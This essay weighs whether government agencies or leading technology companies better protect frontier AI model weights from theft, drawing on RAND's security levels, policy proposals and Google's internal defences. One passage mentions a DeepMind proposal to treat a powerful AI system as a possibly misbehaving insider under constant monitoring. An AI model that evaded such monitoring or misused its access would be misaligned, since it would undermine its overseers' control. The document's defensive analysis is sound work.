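# Do Government Agencies Secure Assets Better Than Leading Technology Companies?

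## The claim and what is being compared

People in computer security and, more recently, AI policy disagree about whether government agencies protect valuable assets better than leading technology companies do. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models (such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind), hold files that foreign governments have good reason to steal. Many proposals for preventing this theft assume that help from the American government would strengthen a company's defences. An article in The Cipher Brief, *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models Is a National Security Priority*, for example, states flatly that AI companies cannot secure these assets alone. Sceptics answer that a firm such as Google already defends itself better than many agencies do, so government involvement might add little protection while causing delays and creating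 new places for secrets to leak.

The files are model weights, the numbers that a model learns during training and that make up the finished model. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American research organisation RAND, explained why a thief would target them first. Training takes enormous amounts of computing, data and skill. RAND cited estimates of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who copies the weights avoids all of this. The thief still needs the model's architecture (the layout into which the numbers fit), but might be able to work it out from the weights. The thief also needs computers to run the model, which RAND estimated would cost less than half a cent for every 750 words or so. The owner cannot monitor or restrict use of the stolen copy. By RAND's count, at least one and arguably two of the most capable models of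 their time have already leaked irretrievably.

A state has further motives. According to the Cipher Brief article, stolen models would strengthen China's armed forces and economy, and models are getting better at finding software flaws and breaking into networks. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard by a task force of engineers from AI companies, data centre operators and government, suggests a newer motive. It is written with a company in mind that is close to automating AI research. That company's most valuable model would be one it uses internally to build successors, and a state that stole the model could use it the same way.

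The debate over whether government agencies or leading technology companies provide better security is mostly about model weights. Companies have other secrets, but they can gather the weights in a few places and guard them. The techniques behind a model are spread across code, documents, messages and people's heads, and a follow-up report by RAND judged them far harder to contain.

### RAND's five security levels

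The protection the weights need depends on who is trying to steal them. RAND interviewed 32 experts, including national security officials, security staff at AI companies and specialists in insider threats. It listed 38 ways of getting at weights, from cracking passwords to bribing employees and armed break-ins. It also sorted attackers into five grades by skill and resources, and described a matching level of security for each.

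| Level | Attackers the system should stop | Some of the measures RAND adds at this level |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random | Multifactor login, access logs, a cloud provider's data centres |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights on servers only, guarded data centres, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, well-funded terrorists, industrial spies, and insiders (employees or contractors who misuse their access) | Software that lets staff use the weights without copying them; two independent layers of security |
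| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups and intelligence agencies, of which the top nations can run more than 100 a year | Hardware that limits how fast data can leave; integrity tests for employees; four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most of the handful of operations to which the most capable states give top priority | A completely isolated network; protection equal to that for Top Secret intelligence; eight independent layers |

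Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it. At the top level, SL5, Thiergart and colleagues describe an attack by 1,000 people whose expertise is years ahead of anything public. The attackers work for years with a budget of up to $1 billion, using infrastructure and access that their state has built up over decades.

RAND is less confident about defending against stronger attackers. It says a system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" the relevant attackers, while an SL5 system is one that "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most of them. The experts behind the scale disagreed about its upper end. Some thought the SL3 measures would already stop every attacker, while others said no system could ever present a significant hurdle to a top-priority operation by a top state. If these pessimists are right, better security still slows attackers, forces them to use more resources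 and perhaps gives defenders a chance to notice them, but neither agencies nor companies can keep model weights safe from a determined state. History gives the pessimists some support, since RAND's examples of severe breaches at organisations that had invested heavily in security include American intelligence agencies as well as Google and Microsoft.

In 2024, RAND wrote that achieving SL5 was "currently not possible" and that realising all of its measures "will likely require assistance from the national security community". In March 2026, Thiergart and colleagues were still working towards making SL5 possible by 2028 or 2029.

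Anthropic (2026) quoted RAND's sentence in February 2026, when it rewrote its safety policy and stopped committing itself to the strongest protections regardless of what its competitors did. A company has an obvious interest in the view that a job is too big for one company, so the quotation adds little evidence. The July version of the policy, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), recommends that the whole industry reach security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" for models that can automate AI research, but does not promise that Anthropic will do so alone. It also recommends that developers show that stolen weights would not make even teams backed by top-tier states significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. These two recommendations are hard to reconcile, because by RAND's definition SL4 stops a leading state's standard operations but not its top-priority ones, which require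 SL5.

### Three claims that often run together

"The government does security better" can mean at least three things:

1. Agencies protect their own systems better than companies protect theirs (the track-record claim).
2. An agency would protect a company's weights better than the company does (the custody claim).
3. A company with government help is safer than the same company without it (the assistance claim).

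These claims are easy to confuse, and much of the disagreement seems to come from people doing so. Suppose a spy agency has lost its own files twice in ten years, while an AI company has lost nothing. The agency intercepts a message showing that a foreign service has recruited a contractor at the company's data centre. It warns the company's head of security, who cancels the contractor's pass. The assistance claim is true in this example because the agency made the company safer, but the track-record claim is false because the agency still has the worse record of protecting its own files.

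An agency's spotless record on its own secret networks can also mislead, because the agency might insist on having a copy of the weights for testing and keep it in a less secure office. Extra, less secure copies of sensitive data are one of the 38 attack routes on RAND's list.

The custody claim needs separate treatment because an agency's methods may not suit a company's product. The surest way to protect a secret file is an air gap, meaning the system holding it has no network connection to the outside. RAND assumed that frontier models must usually be online so that customers can use them, and it doubted that anyone could defend an internet-connected system against a capable and determined state with off-the-shelf products and standard industry practice. An agency that took over a chatbot's weights would face the same problem. The problem would matter less for a model valued mainly for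 research inside the company, which is the kind Thiergart and colleagues consider. They propose keeping such a model on an air-gapped network, with its weights in still more isolated enclaves. A secret agency's methods seem much more useful in that setting.

RAND's sentence about the national security community is only a claim about assistance. It doesn't praise the agencies' own record on security or propose giving them the weights. RAND offers little argument for the claim because its report covers only what companies themselves could do. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, by Nevo, the report's lead author, makes a fuller case. It argues that no existing facility can both make full use of frontier AI and defend it against a top state's priority operations, and that a data centre able to do so is unlikely to appear without government support. The help Nevo wants includes quarterly mock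 attacks by the National Security Agency (NSA), Cyber Command and the CIA, using zero-days (software flaws that the maker doesn't yet know of or hasn't fixed). Nevo also wants the intelligence agencies to warn companies of specific threats, and to grant key staff security clearances faster so they can read the warnings. A clearance is the government's formal decision, after an investigation, that a person may handle secret material.

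Most of that is assistance. The data centre goes further, because the government would own it and run it in partnership with companies, which is at least partial custody. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) makes a similar distinction. A single national AI project close to the American government would probably get the government's strongest security, but the government could also provide strong security to several separate companies, or require it of them and let them work out how to provide it. Forethought adds that a single national project might provoke earlier and more serious attacks, which defenders tend to leave out. Custody could therefore improve security measures without making the weights any safer.

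Companies can use some government know-how without an agency's help. Thiergart and colleagues take their building rules from the published American standard for rooms that hold secret intelligence, and have the company's chief security officer replace the official who would normally approve the room. They doubt that copying is enough for vetting people. They call their five-tier scheme the "strongest feasible private-sector approximation of government clearance programs", but leave open whether a company can vet staff well enough for SL5 without the government's legal powers and information. So the assistance claim seems strongest where a company lacks legal powers or secret information, and weaker where it lacks only good guidance.

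Google, the sceptics' favourite example, also wants more cooperation. Its *AI and the Future of National Security* calls for industry and government to work more closely on cyber defence, citing Salt Typhoon and Volt Typhoon, two hacking campaigns that American officials attribute to China. The appeal shows that a company can rate its own security highly and still want things that only a government has. It is weak evidence that Google's own weights would be safer with official help, because it concerns the country's defences in general and Google gives up nothing by making it.

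### Who is on each side

The American government runs very different kinds of networks, and a claim about "agencies" may refer to any of them. Civilian agencies, such as the Treasury or the Department of Agriculture, mostly use ordinary office systems connected to the internet, because they deal with the public. Defence and intelligence agencies use such systems too, but keep their secrets on classified networks, which are separate from the public internet and open only to people with clearances. The nuclear weapons bodies are another group. CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships* names three laboratories under the National Nuclear Security Administration, Lawrence Livermore, Los Alamos and Sandia, and describes how they are bringing AI into their research. The Energy Department's national laboratories do not fit entirely on either side of the comparison, because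 the government owns them but outside organisations manage them. Nevo uses them as the model for the secure data centre.

A break-in at the Department of Agriculture is therefore very weak evidence about what the NSA could do for an AI company. But the comparison shouldn't ignore civilian agencies altogether, because Nevo's plan gives several of them a role. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps others defend their networks, would help design the screening of AI companies' staff, and the Commerce Department would map the companies' supply chains. Any agency that collects this sort of information becomes a target, so its own security record matters.

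The companies divide mainly into frontier developers and large cloud companies, such as Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which run computing at very large scale for themselves and others. Google is both, through DeepMind. OpenAI and Anthropic are much younger and grew very fast, so Google's record is little guide to theirs. They can get some of a cloud company's protections by renting its services. RAND observes that organisations gain a variety of protections just by using modern platforms and cloud providers, but it says this of SL1. A rented data centre comes with guards and sound hardware, but the tenant must still secure its own laptops, code, passwords and hiring. In the talk *Security*, on protecting data centres and weights, the speaker said that weights were sometimes still stored on researchers' own hardware and laptops, a practice that RAND's scale rules out from SL2 upwards.

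Other accounts of the young companies are harsher. In the essay series Situational Awareness, *Lock Down the Labs* complains that AI companies measure their security against "random tech startups" when they should measure it against key defence projects. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* calls the leading labs "the security equivalent of swiss cheese", relying on an April 2025 report by the consultancy Gladstone AI, whose investigators had unusual inside access. Both pieces argue for a drastic change of policy, and one of Gladstone's more striking findings concerns sabotage rather than theft: an attack that could paralyse a data centre for under $20,000. Still, more recent signs point the same way. CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* reported in September 2026 that researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian firm, had broken into OpenAI. *OpenAI and Anthropic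 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) reports that outside reviewers place both companies at or just below SL3.

Google's reputation for security may not extend to DeepMind. Nevo noted that in its plan for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties, DeepMind promised only SL2, a level that does not cover crime syndicates or insiders. That level is a minimum, and DeepMind's actual protection may well be stronger. Even if it is, Google is the sceptics' best example and probably the company that needs help least, so government assistance could do almost nothing for Google and still help OpenAI a great deal.

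### Kinds of evidence

Several kinds of evidence bear on the three claims, and each has limits. Legal powers and incentives show what each side can do and has reason to do, but not how well it does it. Published designs show what a defender has built, but seldom how well it withstands attack. A break-in proves that a defence failed at least once, but the public learns only of break-ins that somebody found and disclosed, so a side that looks harder or admits more will appear worse. Many of RAND's national security experts said that the vast majority of top-grade state attacks they knew of had never become public. Cases where the same attackers hit agencies and companies together allow a fairer comparison, particularly of dwell time, which is how long an intruder stays inside before anyone notices. Insider thefts test vetting and supervision more than software. Audits and red teams (testers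 who attack a system with its owner's permission) apply a common standard, but the owner often picks the target and keeps the results private. Staff numbers and pay measure effort rather than success. Systems that companies and agencies already secure together are the closest thing to a direct test of the assistance claim, but there are few of them.

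## Powers and incentives on each side

Governments have several powers that a company can't buy or lawfully copy. Large technology companies have advantages of their own, mostly because they own the systems under attack. Each side also has reasons to protect model weights less well than it could.

### Powers particular to governments

Advocates of government help usually start with intelligence about attackers. A company sees an attack only once it reaches the company's systems, but an agency that has broken into a foreign service's network, or recruited someone who works there, may learn of the plan beforehand. Feith told the House Intelligence Committee in 2026 that frontier developers face states with "capabilities and intelligence that no private company can match" (*A New Counterintelligence Map for the AI Age*).

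A public example is *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), an advisory from the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). It names six Chinese companies and describes how they disguise their requests to American models, partly through a grey market of proxies called "transfer stations". The advisory concerns distillation, which means training one model on another's answers, rather than the theft of weights. It is unclear how much the agencies added, because the developers' own logs would hold many of the same details.

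Agencies have legal powers for counterintelligence, the work of finding and stopping foreign spies. The FBI can get a warrant to search a suspect's home or tap a phone, and prosecutors can seek long prison sentences. A company that suspects an engineer can search its own logs, dismiss the engineer and sue. Situational Awareness lists the threat of prison for leaking among the things only a government can provide. But companies already get some of this protection without giving an agency access to their weights. Stealing trade secrets is a crime no matter who owns them, and Feith notes that a jury convicted a former Google engineer in January 2026.

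Hiring laws also restrict what a company may ask of applicants when vetting them, as Ladish (2024) pointed out in *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*. Ladish runs Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, and used to work on Anthropic's security team. Nevo suggests exceptions to employment law and cites as a precedent the rules of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which oversees civilian nuclear plants. Congress could therefore give companies more power to vet their staff.

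Some protective technology is also hard to get outside government. Agencies have classified facilities, NSA-approved encryption equipment for secret material, and tamper-resistant hardware. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* found that, except for classified sites, data centre standards seldom recommend enough protection against emanations, the stray signals that equipment gives off. Nevo wants agencies to license or release more anti-tamper technology, noting that the government has declined to share some of it because it is sensitive.

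Ladish argues that a data centre needs "people with guns", since a thief who can walk out with the hard drives doesn't need to hack anything. Companies can hire armed guards, so the state has an advantage only against attacks too large for guards to handle. Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues (2024), in *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts*, observe that hostile states can easily find data centres, and expect companies to look to governments for active defence.

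A government can also respond to a theft with sanctions or its own hacking, while American law forbids companies from breaking into their attackers' computers. I don't put much weight on this deterrent.

Feith describes China's cyber theft as a continuing danger and recalls that fourteen years ago an NSA director called it "the greatest transfer of wealth in history."

The government's skill at attacking may be the hardest advantage for a company to replace. Ladish thinks states have the best offensive talent, and a company can't know whether it has reached SL5 until people that skilled have tried to break in. Commercial testers are less skilled, and they can't lawfully plant a spy on the staff or tamper with a supplier's products.

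These powers protect companies only if the government uses them, though. Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026) reports that H.R. McMaster, a former national security adviser, told a House hearing in July that American counterintelligence had fallen far behind, partly because resources went to counterterrorism after 2001. The White House had told agencies to help protect AI, but had not set up a dedicated counterintelligence framework like the one it ordered for quantum technology. Feith adds that the government has no systematic way of noticing when a start-up becomes worth spying on. These witnesses wanted the government to do more, so they had reason to stress the gaps. Even so, their testimony is a reason to doubt that companies would get the full benefit of these powers right away.

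### Advantages particular to companies

A large cloud company controls much of its own hardware and software. When its engineers find a flaw, they can rewrite the code and send the fix to every machine, sometimes within hours. An agency using the same product has to wait for the supplier's fix, then test and install it.

Companies such as Google and Microsoft also see attacks on a huge number of other people. A company with billions of accounts may spot a new hacking tool when someone uses it against a customer, and block it before anyone tries it on the company itself. Joyce (2026) told Congress in *Testimony of Sandra Joyce* that Google's threat intelligence group protects the company, its users and its customers by building "the most complete threat picture". Joyce is a Google executive describing her own company, but Zelikow and colleagues also say that people who watch threats directly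 learn more about them. American law stops the NSA from watching private networks at home as freely as it watches foreign ones.

AI companies also know their own models best. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google told the NSA, which has the country's leading codebreakers, about unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. Ladish expects AI to become an important defensive tool and doubts that the government has the expertise to use it well.

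Young frontier developers have less of this control than Google does. *Implications of the AI Security Gap*, an essay by a member of the safety organisation Apollo Research, guesses that a full list of the software a frontier developer's researchers use would be longer than the essay itself, and that hobbyists maintain many of the programs. Writing replacements in-house would reduce the risk of malicious code from outside, but the essay points out that a tool with fewer users also has fewer people finding its flaws.

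### Why companies may underspend

A company has a financial reason to spend on security only until the next dollar would prevent less than a dollar of its own expected losses. If a state steals a model and uses it to attack hospitals or power grids, most of the harm falls on other people, which economists call an externality. Nevo gives the example of a foreign state that plants a hidden way into an AI system for use in wartime. This doesn't hurt the company's profits in peacetime, so the company has little commercial reason to look for the flaw.

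Competition further weakens an AI company's incentive to invest in security. Ladish guessed that reaching SL5 might take about a third of a company's budget, and cited RAND's suggestion that the research could take five years. A company that spent this much alone would fall behind its rivals. The pressure also affects how companies respond to intrusions. The Foundation for American Innovation notes that lost computing time complicates the decision to contain an intruder, so an operator may hesitate to shut machines down when delay most helps the attacker.

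Situational Awareness gives the example of a security measure that slows research by 10%. One company might refuse the measure because its rivals would overtake it. If every American company accepted it, the country would keep 90% of its pace of progress, whereas the essay says that without it everything would be stolen and the country would have no advantage. This comparison overstates the benefit of security, because theft would still leave American companies with their chips and staff, and the measure might not stop every theft. But even if the true figures are much less dramatic, each company still has a reason to refuse a measure that would benefit them all if they all accepted it.

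There is some evidence that frontier developers underspend on security. In 2024 RAND listed urgent measures that they had not fully put in place, most of them feasible within about a year. Ladish predicted the same year that commercial incentives might get companies to SL3, and some to SL4, but not to SL5. That prediction fits the reviews Faisal described in December 2026, which put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3.

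They also fit a simpler explanation, which is that the companies grew faster than their security teams could. Ladish recalls that Anthropic's security team had two part-timers in 2022 and a few dozen people by early 2024. If rapid growth is the main problem, time and hiring will fix much of it. If the externality argument is right, spending will instead level off once additional security stops paying for itself. Two years of evidence isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

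Situational Awareness mentions an apparent counterexample in quantitative trading firms, which keep secrets without a spy agency's help, even though an employee could give them away in an hour's conversation. But a trading firm has a strong incentive to pay for secrecy because it bears nearly all the loss when its strategy leaks, whereas an AI company bears only part of the loss from stolen weights.

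Underspending is a reason for rules or subsidies, but it is little evidence of whether agencies are good at security. A law requiring every developer to reach SL4 would remove the disadvantage of doing so first, without officials having to handle the weights. A shared private standard, such as the draft for SL5, might also help. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes more than 50 participants in that work, including decision-makers from AI companies. However, a company in a hurry can ignore a voluntary standard.

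### Why agencies may also fall short

Agencies don't have to worry about a rival launching its product first, but Congress usually sets their budgets one year at a time. Replacing an old system costs a great deal upfront and saves money only later, so an agency can easily spend years repairing the old one. Agencies also buy most of their software and inherit its flaws. Situational Awareness cites a case in which Russian hackers stole government emails hosted by Microsoft, which reflects badly on both the government and the company.

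Public ownership does not remove the externality either. Suppose an agency keeps a copy of a company's weights for testing and loses it. The company loses its asset and the public suffers the consequences, while the agency loses no revenue. Officials will guard the copy carefully if they expect to be held accountable for losing it, which depends on how the government arranges oversight.

Spy agencies have a further conflict because they use software flaws in their own operations. The American government has a formal procedure, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, for deciding whether to tell a software maker about a flaw or keep it secret. Agencies would face the same choice in Nevo's proposed mock attacks. Companies would have to fix critical findings quickly, but fixing a zero-day can ruin a tool that Ladish says costs millions of dollars to replace. An agency might therefore keep its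 best tools out of the exercise, and a company that passed would look safer than it was.

### The published case for partnership

The main advocates agree that governments and companies each have something the other lacks, but they differ considerably on how involved government should be. Zelikow and colleagues see no prospect of public institutions matching private companies' capital, workforce and knowledge, so they want companies to do most of the work in a partnership that mainly assesses threats from advanced AI, with security as one part. They say governments know how to protect data, secure buildings and vet people, and can handle complex counterintelligence "on their good days". They also warn against relying too heavily on nationalisation or blunt coercion.

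Ladish's argument rests on the claim that the best attackers work for governments and many of the best defenders work for technology companies. Ladish thinks handing the whole problem to the government would be "a recipe for disaster" because agencies have suffered break-ins themselves, move slowly and struggle to pay top engineers. Ladish is open to partial nationalisation but admits to having no clear plan.

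Leopold Aschenbrenner's Situational Awareness takes the strongest position, arguing that only the government has the infrastructure and know-how to protect secrets of this importance, though its own record is imperfect. The essay cites an unnamed security expert who thought that even after an all-out private effort, China could probably still steal an AI lab's model weights if that were its top priority. The expert estimated that getting the risk below 10% would more or less require a government project. The essay gives no reasoning for this single anonymous estimate, so it shouldn't persuade anyone who doubts the conclusion.

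Feith proposes that the government supply classified warnings, help with vetting and investigations, and fast coordination after an attack. In return, companies would meet serious standards for access, monitoring and supplier security.

Nevo's plan is the most detailed. For instance, the NSA and CISA would develop better ways of auditing code and pass them on to companies, while DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, would fund tools for replacing insecure software. Nevo wants the country to develop these tools now and decide later how widely to use them. This partly answers the worry about slowing companies down, since the tools would have no effect on companies until they were deployed. The plan would still be expensive, because the secure data centres alone would cost tens of billions of dollars.

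### Objections

Government help can bring more people into contact with the asset. DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, reported in August that the NSA was taking a key role in the government's voluntary testing programme. "Access" could mean sending questions to a model on the company's own servers, which exposes the weights very little. It could also mean holding a copy of the weights, which gives thieves a second place to steal them from. The strength of this objection depends largely on which kind of access an agency gets.

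Ladish argues that government involvement could reduce the number of weak points, because one central project is easier to guard than many companies. The number falls only if the project replaces the companies' separate efforts. An agency that tests every company's models adds another site to guard without removing any.

Even without the weights, such an agency would hold test results describing several developers' weaknesses, and a thief could steal them all in one break-in. *Against Aschenbrenner* objects more broadly that treating AI as a matter of national security helps create the dangerous rivalry it is meant to describe. This objection seems more convincing against a national AI project than against quiet warnings to companies, because foreign intelligence services already have good reason to spy on frontier developers and a classified briefing would hardly add to it.

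Security also slows work. *Implications of the AI Security Gap* describes researchers waiting for approval to run experiments, discussing ideas with fewer colleagues and losing unrestricted use of the newest models. It suggests that safety research may be hindered more than other work, because much of it requires wide access to the most capable models. The essay still concludes that the added security is worth these drawbacks.

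SL5 would cause most of these delays whoever ran it, so they are a weak argument against government help in particular. They may also affect fewer people than critics fear. Nevo told AI Frontiers (*Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?*, 2025) that most work at AI companies doesn't require direct access to a frontier model's full weights, and that the strictest rules would cover only small groups. Thiergart and colleagues want a standard that preserves as much productivity as possible. Government involvement would, however, add official background checks, which AI Frontiers notes can take months or even years.

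The last objection is about power. Ladish worries about a government having exclusive control of one of the most powerful technologies ever made. The Defense Production Act already lets the president direct private industry for national defence. Zelikow and colleagues read it as allowing the president to make companies join a partnership, claim advanced chips for that partnership and demand information about the companies' work.

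VandeHei's report suggests how government help with security can turn into control. The NSA examines unreleased models more closely than the public knew and occasionally slows their release, and the administration has rejected or pulled back several. It also asked companies to pause encryption-related work, partly for fear that China would steal it. VandeHei broadly approves of the arrangement but compares it to "a secret regulatory regime". Whether or not the decisions were wise, outsiders had no chance to challenge them. Even a partnership that protected the weights perfectly could have this problem.

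### A worked example of theft risk

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a company's weights face four routes of theft, each with its own chance of success in a given year. Government help halves the risks from insiders, hardware suppliers and physical entry but doesn't reduce the risk of hacking over the network. Oversight adds a fifth route, through the agency.

| Route | No help | With help | With help and a new access point |
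|---|---|---|---|
| Network | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Insider | 8% | 4% | 4% |
| Hardware supply | 4% | 2% | 2% |
| Physical entry | 2% | 1% | 1% |
| Agency's access | none | none | 7% |
| **At least one theft in the year** | **22%** | **16%** | **22%** |

If the routes are independent, the chance of no theft during the year is the product of the chances of avoiding theft by each route. Without help that is 0.90 × 0.92 × 0.96 × 0.98, or about 0.78, which leaves a 22% risk of theft. With help the risk falls to about 16%. The new access point cancels this gain once its own theft risk reaches about 7%.

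On these figures, an agency would have to be nearly as likely to leak as the company's entire staff before its help stopped reducing the total risk. An access point with a 2% risk would leave the total at about 18%, which is still better than no help. The margin depends on how useful the help is. An access point with a risk of about 4% would cancel the gain if the help halved only the insider risk, but it would take about 12% if the help halved all four risks.

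In practice, the routes are unlikely to be independent, because the same attacker may try several of them. A state that makes a company its top priority will probably try to hack it and recruit its employees in the same year. At one extreme, the network attack succeeds in every year in which any other route would have worked. Help that halves the three smaller risks then leaves the total risk unchanged at 10%. At the other extreme, no two routes ever succeed in the same year, so the risks add up to 24% without help and 17% with it.

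Attack routes can also depend on each other. If hackers need an employee to plug in a device before they can enter the network, better vetting also reduces the network risk, and the help is worth more than the table shows. But better vetting and guards could also lead attackers to put more effort into hacking. If that raises the network risk from 10% to a little over 16%, the gain disappears even if the agency never leaks anything.

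## Defences as built: Google's systems and classified networks

Google assumes that an attacker may already be on any network, including its own, so it checks each request for access separately. The American intelligence agencies instead keep their secrets on networks that outsiders can't normally reach, and control the buildings, cables and people connected to them.

### Checking the person and the device

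Companies traditionally put a firewall around the office network and trusted whoever was inside. *BeyondCorp* (Ward, 2014) points out that an attacker who gets past the firewall can reach the company's internal systems fairly easily. Google, which had suffered a serious break-in in 2009, decided to stop giving its office network special privileges and to move its internal applications onto the internet. Under the resulting system, which Google calls BeyondCorp, employees go through the same checks whether they are at headquarters or in a café.

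The follow-up paper *BeyondCorp* (Osborn, McWilliams and colleagues, 2016) describes how the checks work. Each laptop or phone has a digital certificate that identifies it. A central inventory draws on more than 15 sources to record facts about the device, such as its installed software, missing updates and latest security scan. A program uses these facts to assign the device a trust tier, and every application has a minimum tier. When an employee opens an application, a gateway allows or refuses the request based on the device's tier, the employee's login and the access rules.

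The tier changes with the state of the device. To keep a high tier, a laptop may need to install the newest operating system update within a few business days. A laptop that lacks minor updates drops to a middle tier and loses access to some applications. One that lacks a critical update may reach only the services that repair it, and a stolen laptop can reach nothing. Gateways usually enforce a change of tier in less than a second. Google once used this to cut off every device that might have been exposed to Stagefright, a serious flaw in Android phones, before those devices had requested access to anything.

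An intruder who gets onto Google's office network therefore gains very little, and a stolen password is of little use on an unknown computer. BeyondCorp is much weaker against an attacker who secretly controls an employee's laptop while the employee is logged in. The requests come from the right person on the right device, and BeyondCorp lowers the laptop's trust tier only if a scanner detects the infection. The device inventory can also be wrong. Osborn and colleagues found that typing errors and swapped parts corrupted its records, and that a single record sometimes described two machines.

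According to Google's *A new approach to enterprise security*, most of the company's staff were using BeyondCorp every day by 2021. Google's *Binary Authorization for Borg*, last updated in May 2024, still lists BeyondCorp among the company's security projects.

BeyondCorp also has to verify the user's identity. Attackers often get passwords by phishing, or luring someone to a fake login page. One-time codes from a phone offer limited protection, because attackers can collect the code on the same page and pass it to the real site within seconds. A security key, a small device that plugs into the computer, solves this problem. When the employee presses a button, the key answers a mathematical challenge. The answer works only for the real site's address, so a fake site can't use it.

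Google began requiring employees to use physical security keys in early 2017. In July 2018 it told KrebsOnSecurity (2018) that nobody had successfully phished any of its more than 85,000 employees on their work accounts since the requirement began. Google was reporting on itself, and its spokesperson claimed "no reported or confirmed account takeovers", which leaves out any that nobody noticed. Still, more than a year without a known case at such a heavily targeted company is good evidence that the keys work. At $20 for a basic key, one for every employee would have cost about $1.7 million, which is very little for Google.

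The keys protect the login but not what an employee does afterwards. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Cost of a Call* (2025) describes criminals who telephoned employees, pretended to be from the IT department and talked them into connecting a malicious program to their company's Salesforce system, an online customer database. In June 2025 similar activity hit one of Google's own Salesforce systems, which held information about small and medium businesses. The thieves copied some of it before Google cut off their access. Google says they got only basic and largely public information, such as business names and contact details. But the same kind of trick could do much more harm if an employee could connect outside programs to a system holding weights.

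### Checking the code and the machine

Binary Authorization is Google's defence against an employee, or a hacker using an employee's account, who tries to steal data by changing a program. It works with Borg, the software that runs Google's services across its data centres. Suppose an engineer adds a few lines to an email program so that it copies users' messages to an outside address. The theft would have to get through these steps:

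1. At least one other engineer must review and approve the change.
2. An isolated system turns the approved code into a working program and attaches a signed record of exactly what went into it.
3. When the engineer tries to run the program, Borg compares the record with the rules for that service.
4. If the program passes, Borg gives it a digital certificate, which it needs to prove its identity to Google's databases.

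An unreviewed program normally fails at the third step, even if the engineer has permission to start programs. Google also checks running programs at least once a day, in case the rules have changed since the programs started.

Two engineers working together could still defeat the system, as could one engineer whose malicious change looks harmless to the reviewer. Google also often can't apply the same review to every change that volunteers make to the open-source programs it uses. During an outage, a developer can override the check. The override alerts the central security team and the service's owners and keeps a snapshot of the code, so an intruder who used it might succeed briefly but would probably be noticed.

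The exception most relevant to AI is for machine learning. Google says that repeated small changes to machine learning code are poorly suited to human review before each run, so it uses alternative controls, which it does not describe. Researchers who train models make this kind of change, and their code needs access to the weights. Google's best-documented protection against a lone insider may therefore protect model weights less completely than users' email.

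Google was still using Binary Authorization in November 2025, when *How Google Does It* (Lees and Chuvakin, 2025) reported that Borg was launching more than four billion containers (packaged programs) a week. Not all of them go through every check, because services without access to sensitive data can have looser rules.

Reviewed code offers little protection if someone has tampered with the machine that runs it. In 2017 Google announced Titan, a security chip it designed for its servers. Titan checks the signature on the machine's start-up code before the main processor runs it, and helps the machine prove its identity to the rest of the network. This defends against an attacker who alters the start-up code while a server is in transit so that the change will survive a complete reinstallation of the server's software. Titan doesn't detect flaws in properly signed code or stop attacks on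 a program that is already running.

Google also pays people to find flaws before attackers do. Its Project Zero team, founded in 2014, examines other companies' software as well as Google's own, and normally gives the maker 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details. Since 2024 the team has worked with Google DeepMind on Big Sleep, an AI system that searches for flaws by itself. This work makes zero-days scarcer and more expensive, but an attacker needs only one that Google has missed.

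DeepMind's own statements about weights are less specific than Google's papers on its other systems. One aim of *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) is to limit how many people can access the weights alone. Researchers would do their normal work through interfaces that never give them the weights file, and security engineers would then strengthen those interfaces. RAND lists a similar measure under SL3. Shah and colleagues also suggest treating a powerful AI system as an insider that might misbehave, by limiting its access and monitoring it constantly. They describe an approach still to be developed, so the paper is weak evidence of how well DeepMind protects its weights today.

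### How agencies build a classified network

The American government runs several classified networks, including SIPRNet for Secret material, JWICS for Top Secret intelligence and the NSA's own NSANet. These networks are usually less isolated than the term "air-gapped", which people often apply to them, suggests. Offices thousands of miles apart have to exchange files, and encryption protects that traffic because it may travel over the same commercial cables as everyone else's.

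The NSA approves the encryption equipment. Some of it is built specially for government use. The agency also allows certain combinations of commercial products, typically with one layer of encryption inside another, so that a flaw in one product doesn't expose the message. A spy who taps the cable can see how much traffic passes and when, but not what it contains. Encryption on the cable doesn't protect the computers at either end, where the file has to be readable.

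Separation protects these networks from most of the world's hackers, who cannot reach them. A recent break-in gives some evidence of the value of separation. The Straits Times' *US spy agencies suffer breach of some unclassified information* (2026) reported in November that hackers had entered a system that the CIA and at least two other agencies use to analyse public information. People familiar with the matter said the hackers did not endanger classified material. These sources were unnamed and spoke soon after the event, but their account fits the idea that agencies protect their secret networks much better than their ordinary ones.

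Malware can still reach an isolated network on a physical device. In 2010 William Lynn, then the US deputy defence secretary, disclosed that a flash drive had carried malware onto the American military's classified networks in 2008. A tampered computer from a supplier could also bring malware in.

Classified networks all need some outside data, such as news and satellite pictures for analysts and software updates for the computers. Agencies move this material through guarded transfer points called cross-domain solutions. The strictest kind is a data diode, a link with a transmitter on one side and only a receiver on the other, so data physically can't flow back. Other transfer points inspect each file, check its secrecy label and remove hidden content. A person may also review anything that moves to a less secret network.

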